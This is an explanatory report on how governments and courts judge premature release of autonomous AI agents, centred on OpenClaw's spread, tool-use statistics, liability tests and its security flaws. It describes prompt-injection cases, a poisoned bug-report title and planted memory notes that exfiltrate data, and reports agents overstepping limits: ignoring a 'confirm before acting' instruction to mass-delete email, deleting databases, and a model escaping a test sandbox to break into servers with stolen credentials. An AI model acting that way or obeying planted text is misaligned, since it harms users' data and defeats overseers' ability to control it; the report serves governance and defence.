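# Regulating the early release of autonomous AI agents: government responses and tests of readiness

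## What are autonomous AI agents, and how quickly have they spread?

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Developers build one by giving a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a memory and tools that let it use other software. A personal agent is an autonomous agent that acts for one consumer through that person's accounts, such as email, calendar and payments. Since late 2025, some of these agents have reached millions of people before their makers had settled the safeguards, and governments have had to decide what to require of products that can delete users' files or spend their money. Judging whether a release came too soon requires understanding how these systems work and who, if anyone, can stop one that goes wrong.

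### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight to Lisbon and she asks her agent to rebook it. The agent first checks the airline's email for the booking reference and her calendar for the time of her first meeting. The model then writes a plan to search for flights that evening, compare fares and book the cheapest flight that lands before ten the next morning. It carries out a step by calling a tool. The model writes a short structured request, such as two airports and a date, and ordinary software runs the request and returns the answer as text. The agent checks this answer against the goal. If the evening flights are full, it revises the plan and tries again, perhaps many times, before it reports back.

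Now suppose the model misreads the calendar and gets the day of the meeting wrong, as Thursday instead of Wednesday. A chatbot that made this mistake would recommend the wrong flight, and the traveller would probably notice, but an agent with a booking tool would buy the ticket. The check at the end of the loop may not catch the error, because the same model does the checking and still has the wrong day.

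*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sorts agents' tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Although the model determines how prone an agent is to err, whether an error does damage depends on the tools. Stein cites agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which they could do only because they had tools for irreversible actions.

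A smaller but much better-known mishap occurred in February 2026, when Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it mass-delete her email. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). Her instruction was just more text for the model to take into account. Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) that agents can bypass or "forget" such instructions, and recommends approval steps that the surrounding software enforces.

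### The working vocabulary

A permission lets an agent read, change, send or spend something in a particular system. Reading the traveller's inbox and charging her credit card are separate permissions. Least privilege is the security rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, so the rebooking agent would get access to her airline account and calendar but not her tax folder. OpenClaw's default settings don't follow this rule. According to IMDA, the agent inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it, so it can open any file that the user can open.

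Prompt injection is an attack in which text the agent reads, such as an email or web page, contains instructions that the agent then follows. In January 2026, for example, an attacker filed a bug report against Cline, an AI coding assistant, and used the title to instruct the AI agent sorting such reports to install a package of the attacker's choosing. The attack works because a language model receives its user's instructions and other people's text in the same input, and nothing reliably distinguishes the two.

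A skill is an add-on file of instructions or code, often written by a third party, that gives an agent a new ability. The traveller might download one for using a particular airline's website. A CVE is a numbered entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A bug that let a stranger take over her agent would get an entry, and OpenClaw has hundreds.

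The developer builds the agent or the model inside it, and the deployer uses it in a business or service. If a travel company offers customers a booking agent that runs on OpenAI's model, OpenAI is the model's developer and the travel company is the deployer. These terms fit households less well than companies. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop at home has no business or service but still does much of a deployer's work, because IMDA expects users to put guardrails in place themselves.

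### How much the user still decides

Agents differ widely in how often they consult the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, ranks them in five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator. A traveller, for example, searches for flights herself, and the agent offers suggestions but carries out none of them until she approves. As a collaborator, she splits the work with the agent and can take over its share at any point. As a consultant, she no longer has direct control. The agent makes the plan and carries it out, asking about her preferences along the way, and she can comment or pause it. At the fourth level, she is an approver who signs off on what the agent proposes, and at the fifth, she is an observer who watches it work.

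The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. Autonomy is also separate from the range of tools an agent can use. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only use a calculator is highly autonomous, though it can do very little.

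This seems right, and it means developers cannot excuse a hasty release by claiming that a powerful model leaves them no choice about how freely it acts. The choice is still difficult, because limiting an agent's freedom can make it less useful. Krebs on Security observes that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life. A traveller who must approve forty separate steps may find it no easier than booking the flight herself. Stein adds that reviewing becomes arduous once agents rely on general-purpose tools such as a web browser, because the same tool can fetch a needed document or malware.

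### How OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw came out in November 2025. Its creator, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, wrote on OpenClaw's site that it started as a "weekend project" named WhatsApp Relay. It connected a language model to a messaging app so that a person could text her own computer and have it do things. The project was renamed Clawd and then Clawdbot, both puns on Anthropic's Claude model, until Anthropic's lawyers objected. It was called Moltbot for three days in late January 2026 and has been called OpenClaw since. IMDA describes its origin as a "vibe-coding" hobby, meaning that Steinberger had AI write the code from plain-language requests, and notes that it had no extensive security testing before release.

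It spread very fast. By the end of January it had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and had drawn 2 million visitors in one week. Fortune (2026) reported a record 145,000 stars in early February. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) counted 196,000 on 15 February, along with 10,000 code changes by 600 contributors, less than three months after the first change. Two weeks later it had 247,000 stars. Some of the attention came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January and had 1.5 million registered agents within a week.

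Stars are a poor measure of use, though, because people can bookmark a project with a star without installing it. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported millions of installations within days and said that Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines for their agents. The installation figure is much harder to confirm than the number of stars because users don't have to register their copies. Development continued after the publicity faded. The OpenClaw project credited 933 contributors, 569 of them new, for version 2.0, which came out on 30 August 2026 and was simpler to install.

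People could adopt OpenClaw without any company's approval. Its licence lets anyone copy, alter and run the code free of charge, and users install and run it on their own machines (Binns 2026), so they need no app store or purchase order. On an office computer, they may not need the IT department either, because the agent works with the files and logins they already have.

With a hosted service, such as Meta's personal agent Muse, the company instead runs the agent on its own servers, so it decides which permissions exist and how many people may sign up. It can also repair a flaw for all users at once or shut the service down. Steinberger could publish a repair for OpenClaw, but each user has to install it, and old copies keep running until their owners update or remove them. OpenClaw usually sends its reasoning work to an outside model such as Claude or GPT, and the model's provider can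 refuse to serve it. That refusal is only a partial substitute for an off switch, because it would slow people down more than stop them; they can switch to another model, such as one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The hosted agent is still not safer in every respect. Anyone can inspect and fix open-source code, as hundreds of volunteers have, whereas outsiders depend on the hosting company for most of what they know about its service. But a hosted agent is much easier to regulate, because a regulator can order the company to change or withdraw it. When Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw in March 2026, their rules applied instead to the state bodies and banks that might run it.

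### What 177,000 tools reveal

One popular program is weak evidence about agents in general. Stein's study takes a wider view by counting tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting agents to other software. A developer who wants agents to be able to use a calendar, for example, publishes a small program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools.

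Stein searched GitHub for projects with at least one star that mentioned an MCP server, added entries from the Smithery registry, and checked the result against two popular lists. A language model then removed documentation, unrelated code and other false matches. This reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, covering November 2024 to February 2026. The model also labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action. Fourteen human experts labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time, which is decent but leaves nearly one label in five open to dispute.

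Action tools made up 36% of published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period. Among tools from registered companies, that share rose from 21% to 71%, so hobbyists do not account for the trend. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer, which let an agent do nearly anything a person at the keyboard could. The number of servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Total monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million over the same months.

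These numbers are an imperfect measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records from the two main public registries for code packages. A download records an installation but doesn't show how often agents then call the tool, and a developer who sets up a new virtual machine every day adds a download each time. The records also omit copies that companies keep on private mirrors, servers that run remotely, and the ready-made connectors inside consumer chatbots. Stein suggests that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what firms use routinely. The mix of tasks fits that interpretation, since 90% of downloads were for software development and other IT work.

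The headline figure of 65% has a further limitation, because download counts exist for servers but not for individual tools. Stein assumed that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. A server with one tool for reading files and three for changing them therefore counts three to one towards action, even if its users only ever read files. The 65% is best taken as the share of installed tools that can act, not as a measure of how often agents act. That share is arguably more relevant to what an agent could do if it made a mistake or an attacker took control of it.

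### Use by firms and consumers in late 2026

Surveys of firms measure actual use more directly, and the best of them covers British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth such survey the bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results, which the two regulators published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included a detailed section on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

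The breakdown by autonomy changes the picture considerably:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a human decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two firms. Only 16% used agents to send automated messages to customers, and no more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, including firms that planned to do so in the coming year. The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, and firms with well-developed AI programmes may have been more likely to complete the long form.

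A global survey from April found lower numbers. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), 52% of financial firms were experimenting with agents, and around 21% were past the pilot stage, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the same survey. The April and October surveys asked different firms different questions, so the gap between their results is weak evidence of growth over that period.

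Pollsters have mostly asked consumers what they would accept. In *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks*, Ingham (2026) reported a November poll by the research firm Attest in which three-quarters of British adults were willing to hand financial tasks to AI, but few of them would let an AI assistant move their savings or trade their investments.

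## When is a release premature and not merely early?

Software companies often release products early, before finishing them. Users get something useful sooner, and the company finds out what to fix. A release is premature only if the developer lacks adequate evidence that the risks are acceptable and that someone can contain them. People who accept this definition can still disagree about whether OpenClaw or Muse was released prematurely, because they disagree about how much evidence is adequate and who has to supply it. Judges, regulators and software companies have developed several tests, but all of them have problems when applied to agents.

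### Negligence and recklessness

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), an American appeals court considered a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of that precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under his test, skipping a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, meaning its burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent.

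Suppose a developer could add a confirmation step to its agent's payment tool for $200,000. Without the step, there is a 1% chance of a fault that costs users $50 million, so the expected harm is $500,000. If the step would prevent all of that harm, leaving it out is negligent. If it would prevent only a third, or about $167,000, the developer can reasonably leave it out. Delaying the release is also a precaution, and its burden includes the benefits users miss in the meantime.

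Most lost market share doesn't count as part of the burden, because if a rival serves the same customers equally well, the profit has only moved from one company to another. A developer also can't excuse a missing safeguard by pointing out that its competitors lack it too. Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to warn them. Few other tugs of the time had working radios either.

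The test suits barges because shipowners and insurers know roughly how often barges break loose. No such record exists for a new kind of agent, so the probability P is a guess. A court has to make that guess after an accident, when it is hard to believe the accident was ever unlikely. The test also adds up gains and losses across everyone, so it can approve a release that saves a million people a few minutes each but empties the bank accounts of a hundred others.

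Recklessness is a more serious fault. A reckless person knows that she is taking a substantial and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, the chief information security officer and deputy general counsel of the software company Ivanti, says that AI companies' accountability will depend on what they knew and what guardrails they had. He compares them to the owner of a tiger who leaves its cage unlocked, though he isn't sure the models are that dangerous. The comparison is harsher than he may have intended, because under the common law a tiger's keeper generally has to pay for the injuries it causes even if she locked the cage with care. If agents were like tigers, a company's liability would not depend on what it knew.

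A test based on awareness also favors developers that don't look for risks. A developer that tests its agent thoroughly and records what went wrong creates evidence that it knew the risk, while one that never tested can claim it didn't know. So although some of the worst releases are reckless, a release can be premature without being reckless.

### Making the developer prove its case

In a negligence case, the injured person usually has to prove fault after the harm, whereas strict precautionary rules make the developer prove safety beforehand. Under the mild version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote in 1998, goes further and puts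 the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Drug regulation already works this way, since a company must show a regulator that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

This rule has an advantage for agents, because the developer has the test results, logs and engineers, and an injured user has almost nothing. But probably no developer could meet a strict version of it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023), an OpenAI white paper, concedes that developers cannot guarantee how a model will behave and adds that rare errors compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 40-step task without a mistake only 67% of the time.

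Waiting also hurts people. For example, someone whose disability makes ordinary booking sites unusable goes without help every month that a good agent stays off the market. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that a strict precautionary rule would forbid precautions too, because they carry their own risks. It seems more reasonable to scale the burden of proof to the damage an error could do, so that a developer would need much stronger evidence before letting an agent send money than before letting it read a calendar.

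### The case for releasing early

Iterative deployment means releasing an early version, watching how people use it, and correcting its faults before releasing the next. Its supporters argue that no laboratory can reproduce millions of real inboxes or the ingenuity of real attackers, so extra months of testing improve safety less than they seem to. Shavit and colleagues gave this argument some support when they described a long tail of tasks and events that testers cannot anticipate, a problem that had already held back self-driving cars. They saw few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use.

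Withholding a hosted agent with working safeguards may not reduce the risk, because someone who cannot get it might install OpenClaw without safeguards instead.

This is a good argument for releasing an agent to some users, but a much weaker one for releasing it to everyone, because a few thousand volunteers can reveal most of the common faults that a million customers would. The argument also assumes that the developer hears about faults and can repair them, which is harder when each user runs a separate copy. Finally, it assumes that the first serious failure will be small enough to learn from.

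In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but people then know too little about its harms to know what to change. By the time they do know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Both sides of the debate over early release can cite Collingridge's dilemma. Those who favour waiting want to impose controls while that is still easy, and those who favour release reply that nobody can learn which controls an agent needs if nobody uses it.

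Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can reverse. A company can shut down an agent with 10,000 users in an afternoon, but once a million small businesses pay their staff through it, shutting it down would itself be a disaster. Shavit and colleagues worried that some agents might become as hard to switch off as the banking system or the electric grid. The dilemma suggests that a release nobody can undo needs better evidence, though it doesn't determine when to release an agent.

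### What a three-month delay is worth

An invented example shows what the disagreement comes down to. A developer is about to launch an agent to 1 million users. If it waits three months to improve the safeguards, each user misses $5 of benefit, so the delay costs $5 million. In return, waiting removes 80% of the risk for that period. Part of the risk is ordinary errors, such as wrong bookings, which would cost $0.5 million over the three months. The rest is the chance, p, of one shared flaw that hits every user at once and costs each of them $500, or $500 million in total. Waiting pays if

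0.8 × ($0.5 million + p × $500 million) > $5 million.

Dividing both sides by 0.8 gives $0.5 million + p × $500 million > $6.25 million, so p must exceed 5.75/500, or 1.15%. The ordinary errors barely matter, since preventing every one of them would recover only a tenth of the cost of waiting. Nearly everything depends on p:

| Chance of the shared flaw in the three months | Expected harm that waiting prevents | Net result of waiting |
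|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.8 million | loses $4.2 million |
| 1.15% | $5.0 million | breaks even |
| 2% | $8.4 million | gains $3.4 million |
| 5% | $20.4 million | gains $15.4 million |

Sensible engineers could disagree about whether p is 0.1% or 5%, and they would have no data to settle it. The developer will soon have excellent data on ordinary errors, because a million users make millions of separate bookings. But a flaw that strikes everyone at once is a single event, so three months of use by a million people is only one observation. If the true chance were 2% a quarter, the probability of ten quarters without a disaster would still be 82%, compared with 95% if the true chance were 0.5%. Two and a half years without a disaster would therefore reveal little about whether the true chance was above or below 1.15%, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

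Shavit and colleagues explain why such failures are plausible and hard to foresee. Models that learn from similar data tend to malfunction in similar ways, and malicious text that corrupts one can corrupt others. Whether this happens depends on the agent's surroundings as well as the model, and the surroundings keep changing. In their example, a company's loan chatbot normally fails 1% of the time, and a few employees handle those cases. The company cannot tell from this routine that one day every conversation will fail at once. Attackers make p even harder to estimate, because it depends partly on how much they could steal, which grows with every new user.

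The other numbers are also debatable. If most faults appear only in real use, as supporters of iterative deployment believe, three more months of testing might remove just 10% of the risk, and waiting would be worthwhile only if p exceeded 9.9%. Instead of waiting, the developer could reduce the possible loss. Capping each user's loss from the flaw at $50 would raise the threshold from 1.15% to 11.5%. Launching to 10,000 users first would not change the threshold, since costs and benefits shrink together, but it would reduce the worst-case loss from $500 million to $5 million.

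So far, the people who bear the risk also get the benefit. Suppose the shared flaw also lets criminals send convincing requests for money from each user's account, and that friends and colleagues lose another $500 for every user. The total loss doubles to $1 billion, and the threshold halves to about 0.58%. If p is 0.8%, users who consider only themselves will want the agent now, although waiting would be better overall. When the risk also falls on other people in this way, strong demand for an agent is poor evidence that its developer was right to release it.

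Even a favourable total would not settle whether the release is premature, because the outsiders never agreed to the risk and get none of the $5. Making the developer compensate them would help by giving it a reason to count their losses. But few developers could pay $1 billion, and a volunteer who gives code away could pay almost nothing.

### Should developers build some agents at all?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that releasing a fully autonomous agent would be premature at any date. The paper, written by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, ranks agents by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, ordinary software prints the model's output. At successive levels, the model chooses between paths, picks tools and their inputs, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest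 level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

Mitchell and colleagues considered how more autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety, drawing on earlier research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They found that it can increase both benefits and risks for efficiency, and that it increases the risks for privacy, safety and security. Their argument depends crucially on who controls the code. Below the top level of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can reach and can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code can create breaches that no developer foresaw, and perhaps get round its own guardrails. They therefore prefer semi-autonomous agents, which people still partly control. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported over 2,000 Soviet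 missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

Some researchers argue that full autonomy could counterbalance human error, or that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous by nature and could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even such a system should stay under some human control.

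The paper draws its line in an awkward place. Its ranking puts any model that writes and runs new code at the top level, while its introduction adds the words "beyond predefined constraints". That addition matters a great deal, because a coding agent in a sealed test environment may write and run programs without being able to reach anything valuable. An agent with a single payment tool could empty a bank account without writing any code. Showing that risk rises with autonomy also does not show that the risk exceeds the benefit, and the paper's conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit fits poorly with its own finding that agents can become more helpful as they need less guidance. Its sounder argument is that a person must really be able to stop the agent, whatever its level.

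OpenAI's 2023 paper assumed the opposite, that agents were coming and that everyone involved needed agreed duties. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. Each party can blame the others, because the developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have refused to let it shop, and the airline could have demanded a human's consent.

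"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes seven practices as a baseline for judging developers, deployers and users. They would check that an agent suits its task, restrict its actions and require approval for important ones, give it cautious default behaviour, keep its reasoning and actions readable, have a second AI monitor them, make the agent traceable to someone responsible, and ensure that a person could always turn it off. The paper also calls for at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

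Shavit and colleagues raised most of the objections to this plan themselves. They left open how much testing is enough, and none of their practices covers how to stop attackers from hijacking an agent, which has since become a central problem. They warned that people who must approve many actions may approve them without thinking. They also foresaw adoption races, in which every firm would prefer to go slowly but hurries for fear of losing customers. A voluntary baseline is weakest under that pressure. Still, a court can compare a developer's conduct with even an incomplete baseline.

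### How courts tie care to autonomy

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes, which it describes as the first such document from any country's highest court. Under article 3, as printed in 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), a developer, provider or user is liable only if it was at fault, unless another law presumes fault or imposes liability without it. The article sets out a test close to Hand's, but without numbers. Judges should weigh the setting and the AI's degree of autonomy, transparency and potential risks. They should also consider what precautions the developer and provider took, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

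Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, notes that the opinion guides courts in applying existing law and creates no new law, though it carries significant authority. The court chose the fault rule to avoid discouraging innovation while the industry is young. Its judicial committee also wanted to restrain developers' urge for profit and make them take more responsibility for safety, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) in the court's own newspaper, 人民法院报.

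Article 3 leaves open whether greater autonomy raises or lowers a developer's duty of care. The more convincing reading is that whoever has more control owes the greater duty. Li Jian, a judge who heads one of the court's divisions, said of copyright cases that responsibility should match the ability to control and the duty of care (程, *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, 2026). When an agent works unattended, its user controls very little, so more of the duty should fall on whoever designed it to work that way. A developer could argue in response that it had no way to foresee what a highly autonomous agent would do. The law professor Sun Haoliang adds that high-risk uses such as medicine and finance raise the provider's duty of care without changing the fault rule (法治日报, *规则转译*, 2026).

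Under Chinese law, the driver of a car with an assistance system is supposed to stay in control. In February, Caixin Global's *China’s top court rules drivers are liable for cars with assistance systems* (2026) reported a guiding case in which the court held drivers primarily responsible even if they leave the driver's seat. The September opinion lets courts divide the losses from accidents involving these cars among the driver, manufacturer and seller, as the legal scholar Shen Weixing explained in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). But a driver can brake, whereas Summer Yue could not stop OpenClaw from her phone, so treating her like a driver would give her a duty she had no good means of carrying out.

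One case shows how a chatbot provider can meet its duty. A user sued after a chatbot promised to pay him or her ¥100,000 if its answer was wrong, and the law firm Gowling WLG reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the court found that the provider had reviewed illegal content strictly, warned users about the tool's limits and taken practical measures to improve accuracy. The same precautions should not be enough for an agent, because a warning does much less for someone whose agent has already sent the money than for someone who can check an answer before relying on it.

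The court was more lenient towards free software. 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) explains that judges may excuse a developer who gives away open-source code and discloses its functions and security risks. That provision is in the opinion's section on intellectual property, so it is unclear whether it would protect someone like Steinberger from a claim over deleted files.

The United States has no comparable national standard, and its courts generally apply state law case by case. Zhao notes that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt US law covers agents that go rogue.

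### Calls for criminal liability

Demands for criminal penalties followed a series of break-ins by AI models. According to Tucker, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that one of its systems had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. A developer can evidently lose control of an agent before releasing it.

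*On the Money* (Baker, 2026) compares AI executives to drunk drivers. Baker, an economist, argues that they are failing to control a product they know to be dangerous and should face fines, prosecution and jail. He would prefer sensible regulation but does not trust the current US administration to provide it. In *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026), the technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck also wants the threat of prison. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says there that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks should be "held legally accountable", which need not mean criminal charges. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable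 for hacking incidents.

Tucker reports that some legal experts expect prosecutors to face an extremely high burden under existing law, because the models acted autonomously and there is no evidence that anyone designed them to hack. An offence based on recklessness would be easier to prove. A prosecutor could then cite OpenAI's 2023 paper as evidence that the company knew the risk. In that paper, Shavit and colleagues warned that existing sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run risky software, might not contain highly capable agents. Other companies might respond to such a prosecution by publishing fewer warnings.

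China's top court is more cautious. In an opinion, it tells judges to punish deliberate crimes severely but to handle innovative conduct in AI research and use with care.

Baker's comparison suggests a way to avoid having to prove what a company knew. A driver can commit an offence without intending harm or hurting anyone, because the police measure the alcohol in his blood against a legal limit. A similar law for agents would need something that outsiders can observe before any harm occurs.

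### Four things an outsider can check

No single measurement can show that an agent's release is premature in the way a breath test can show that a driver has drunk too much. Outsiders can rarely tell how likely a disaster is, how large it would probably be or what the developer knew, but they can check four things that provide partial evidence of these.

An agent's security record, meaning the flaws people have found in it and what the developer did about them, is a proxy for P. The record cannot be used to calculate the chance of the next shared flaw, but a developer that keeps making the same basic mistake has probably left others in place. The record can be misleading, because more people look for flaws in a popular open-source project like OpenClaw, which can make its record look worse than that of a less closely examined agent.

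An agent's permissions are a proxy for L, since it can do only as much damage as its access allows. Permissions are also easier to verify than a probability. In the invented example, capping each user's loss at $50 raised the threshold for waiting tenfold. A court can also see from the permissions how much control the user gave up.

A staged rollout is a proxy for what the developer had learned before it put more people at risk and for how easily it could still reverse the release. A pilot too small to reveal a rare flaw may still show whether the developer stops when the results are bad. The launch date alone can mislead, because an agent's powers may grow afterwards. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes financial firms that introduce an agent to support human decisions and then gradually relax its confirmation requirements.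 Eventually the agent has the authority of a high-risk system but is still governed by the rules of a cautious pilot. The paper quotes a description of how this happens, "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". Each new permission is in effect another release and needs its own evidence.

Incident response can substitute for containment. If the developer in the example noticed the shared flaw and stopped the agent after a tenth of users had lost money, the loss would be $50 million instead of $500 million, the same saving as the $50 cap. The developer's response also helps distinguish bad luck from recklessness, because a developer that leaves the agent running after receiving reports of a dangerous fault can no longer say it did not know.

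## What does an agent's security record show?

OpenClaw's security record is long and mostly public, so outsiders can check which flaws people found, how serious they were and how the project responded. IMDA reported that OpenCVE, a vulnerability tracker, listed over 400 CVEs (publicly catalogued flaws) for OpenClaw by late April 2026, five months after its release. Over 100 were rated high, meaning they could lead to major damage such as data theft. More than 10 were rated critical, meaning a stranger could easily take full control of the system over the internet. OpenClaw had released over 100 updates by then.

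Other counts for the same month differ widely. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) cites trackers that list just over 10 CVEs and about 100 advisories, and notes that other trackers count by different rules. An advisory is a notice of a flaw, published on GitHub with or without a CVE number. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that the project had published 535 advisories by 30 April, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 602 by 15 May.

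The most systematic study, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), sorts 470 advisories by the part of the software at fault. The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by mid-February, and another 150 followed in twelve days, while the project was still merging fixes for the earlier ones. The remaining 247 arrived between March and 15 April.

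### Where the weaknesses lie

By default, OpenClaw accepted connections from every network its computer had joined, including the public internet, so strangers could reach many copies of it. The security firm SecurityScorecard argued that such a powerful tool should accept connections only from the computer itself, Techzine reports. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester who breaks into systems, found hundreds of control pages open to anyone. He wrote on X that an intruder could read every password and key the agent used, read months of private messages, and change what the owner saw, according to Krebs on Security.

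A single flaw can do a lot of damage because every part of the agent has all its user's privileges. Zhang and colleagues point out that the component that reads a message has the same access to the machine as the one that runs commands. No internal barrier contains a fault in either. The worst place for a fault is the gateway, the central program that connects the other parts and decides whom to trust. Suwansathit and colleagues traced 121 of the 470 advisories to it, including 7 rated critical and 47 rated high.

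According to IMDA, OpenClaw may also take instructions from any participant in a shared Slack channel without further checks. Another 119 advisories concerned its links to 15 messaging platforms. All arose because the software recognised authorised people by details that users of those platforms can change. This type of weakness has persisted. On 26 September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a high-severity flaw in OpenClaw's Slack component, which lacked an authorisation check.

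Skills bring in other people's code and instructions. The security firm Koi Security first audited ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, on 1 February and identified 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. By 16 February the number was 824, and Li and colleagues give a later total of 1,184. The rise from 341 to 824 is hard to interpret because Koi Security was widening its search while attackers were uploading more, so the share of skills that were malicious may have gone up or down. Some malicious skills posed as YouTube downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and installed a program that steals data from Apple computers. In those early months the project had no security response team and did not require anyone to review a skill before publication.

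Planted instructions can outlast the message that carried them, because OpenClaw keeps a memory of its user's preferences and past work. IMDA gives an example of two notes in that memory that each look harmless alone. One tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report. The other tells it to export any data gathered this way to an outside backup. When the user later asks for a financial report, the agent follows both notes and sends the data to the attacker, even if it has been restarted.

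Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the text that the model reads, and 28 concerned skills and plug-ins. Most of the others were ordinary software faults, such as missing checks, which a programmer can fix. Prompt injection has no comparable fix, and a malicious skill is a defect in someone else's code. A project could therefore patch every CVE on its list and leave the risks most specific to agents largely unaddressed.

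### Why the raw count misleads

The number of known flaws rises when programmers write bad code, but also when more people look for flaws. AISLE, a company that sells AI security analysis, credits its system with finding 15 of the first 73 flaws disclosed in OpenClaw. On 19 March a single researcher filed eight reports of critical flaws, each with a fix. These reports made OpenClaw's record look much worse, but the software was no less safe that evening. The blogger oolong-tea-2026 observed in *Eight Critical Bugs, One Day* that all eight bugs had existed the day before.

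AI tools now find flaws faster than people can deal with them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to search other people's software for flaws. Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knew of attackers using two of them, which suggests that a CVE entry is usually a poor predictor of an actual attack.

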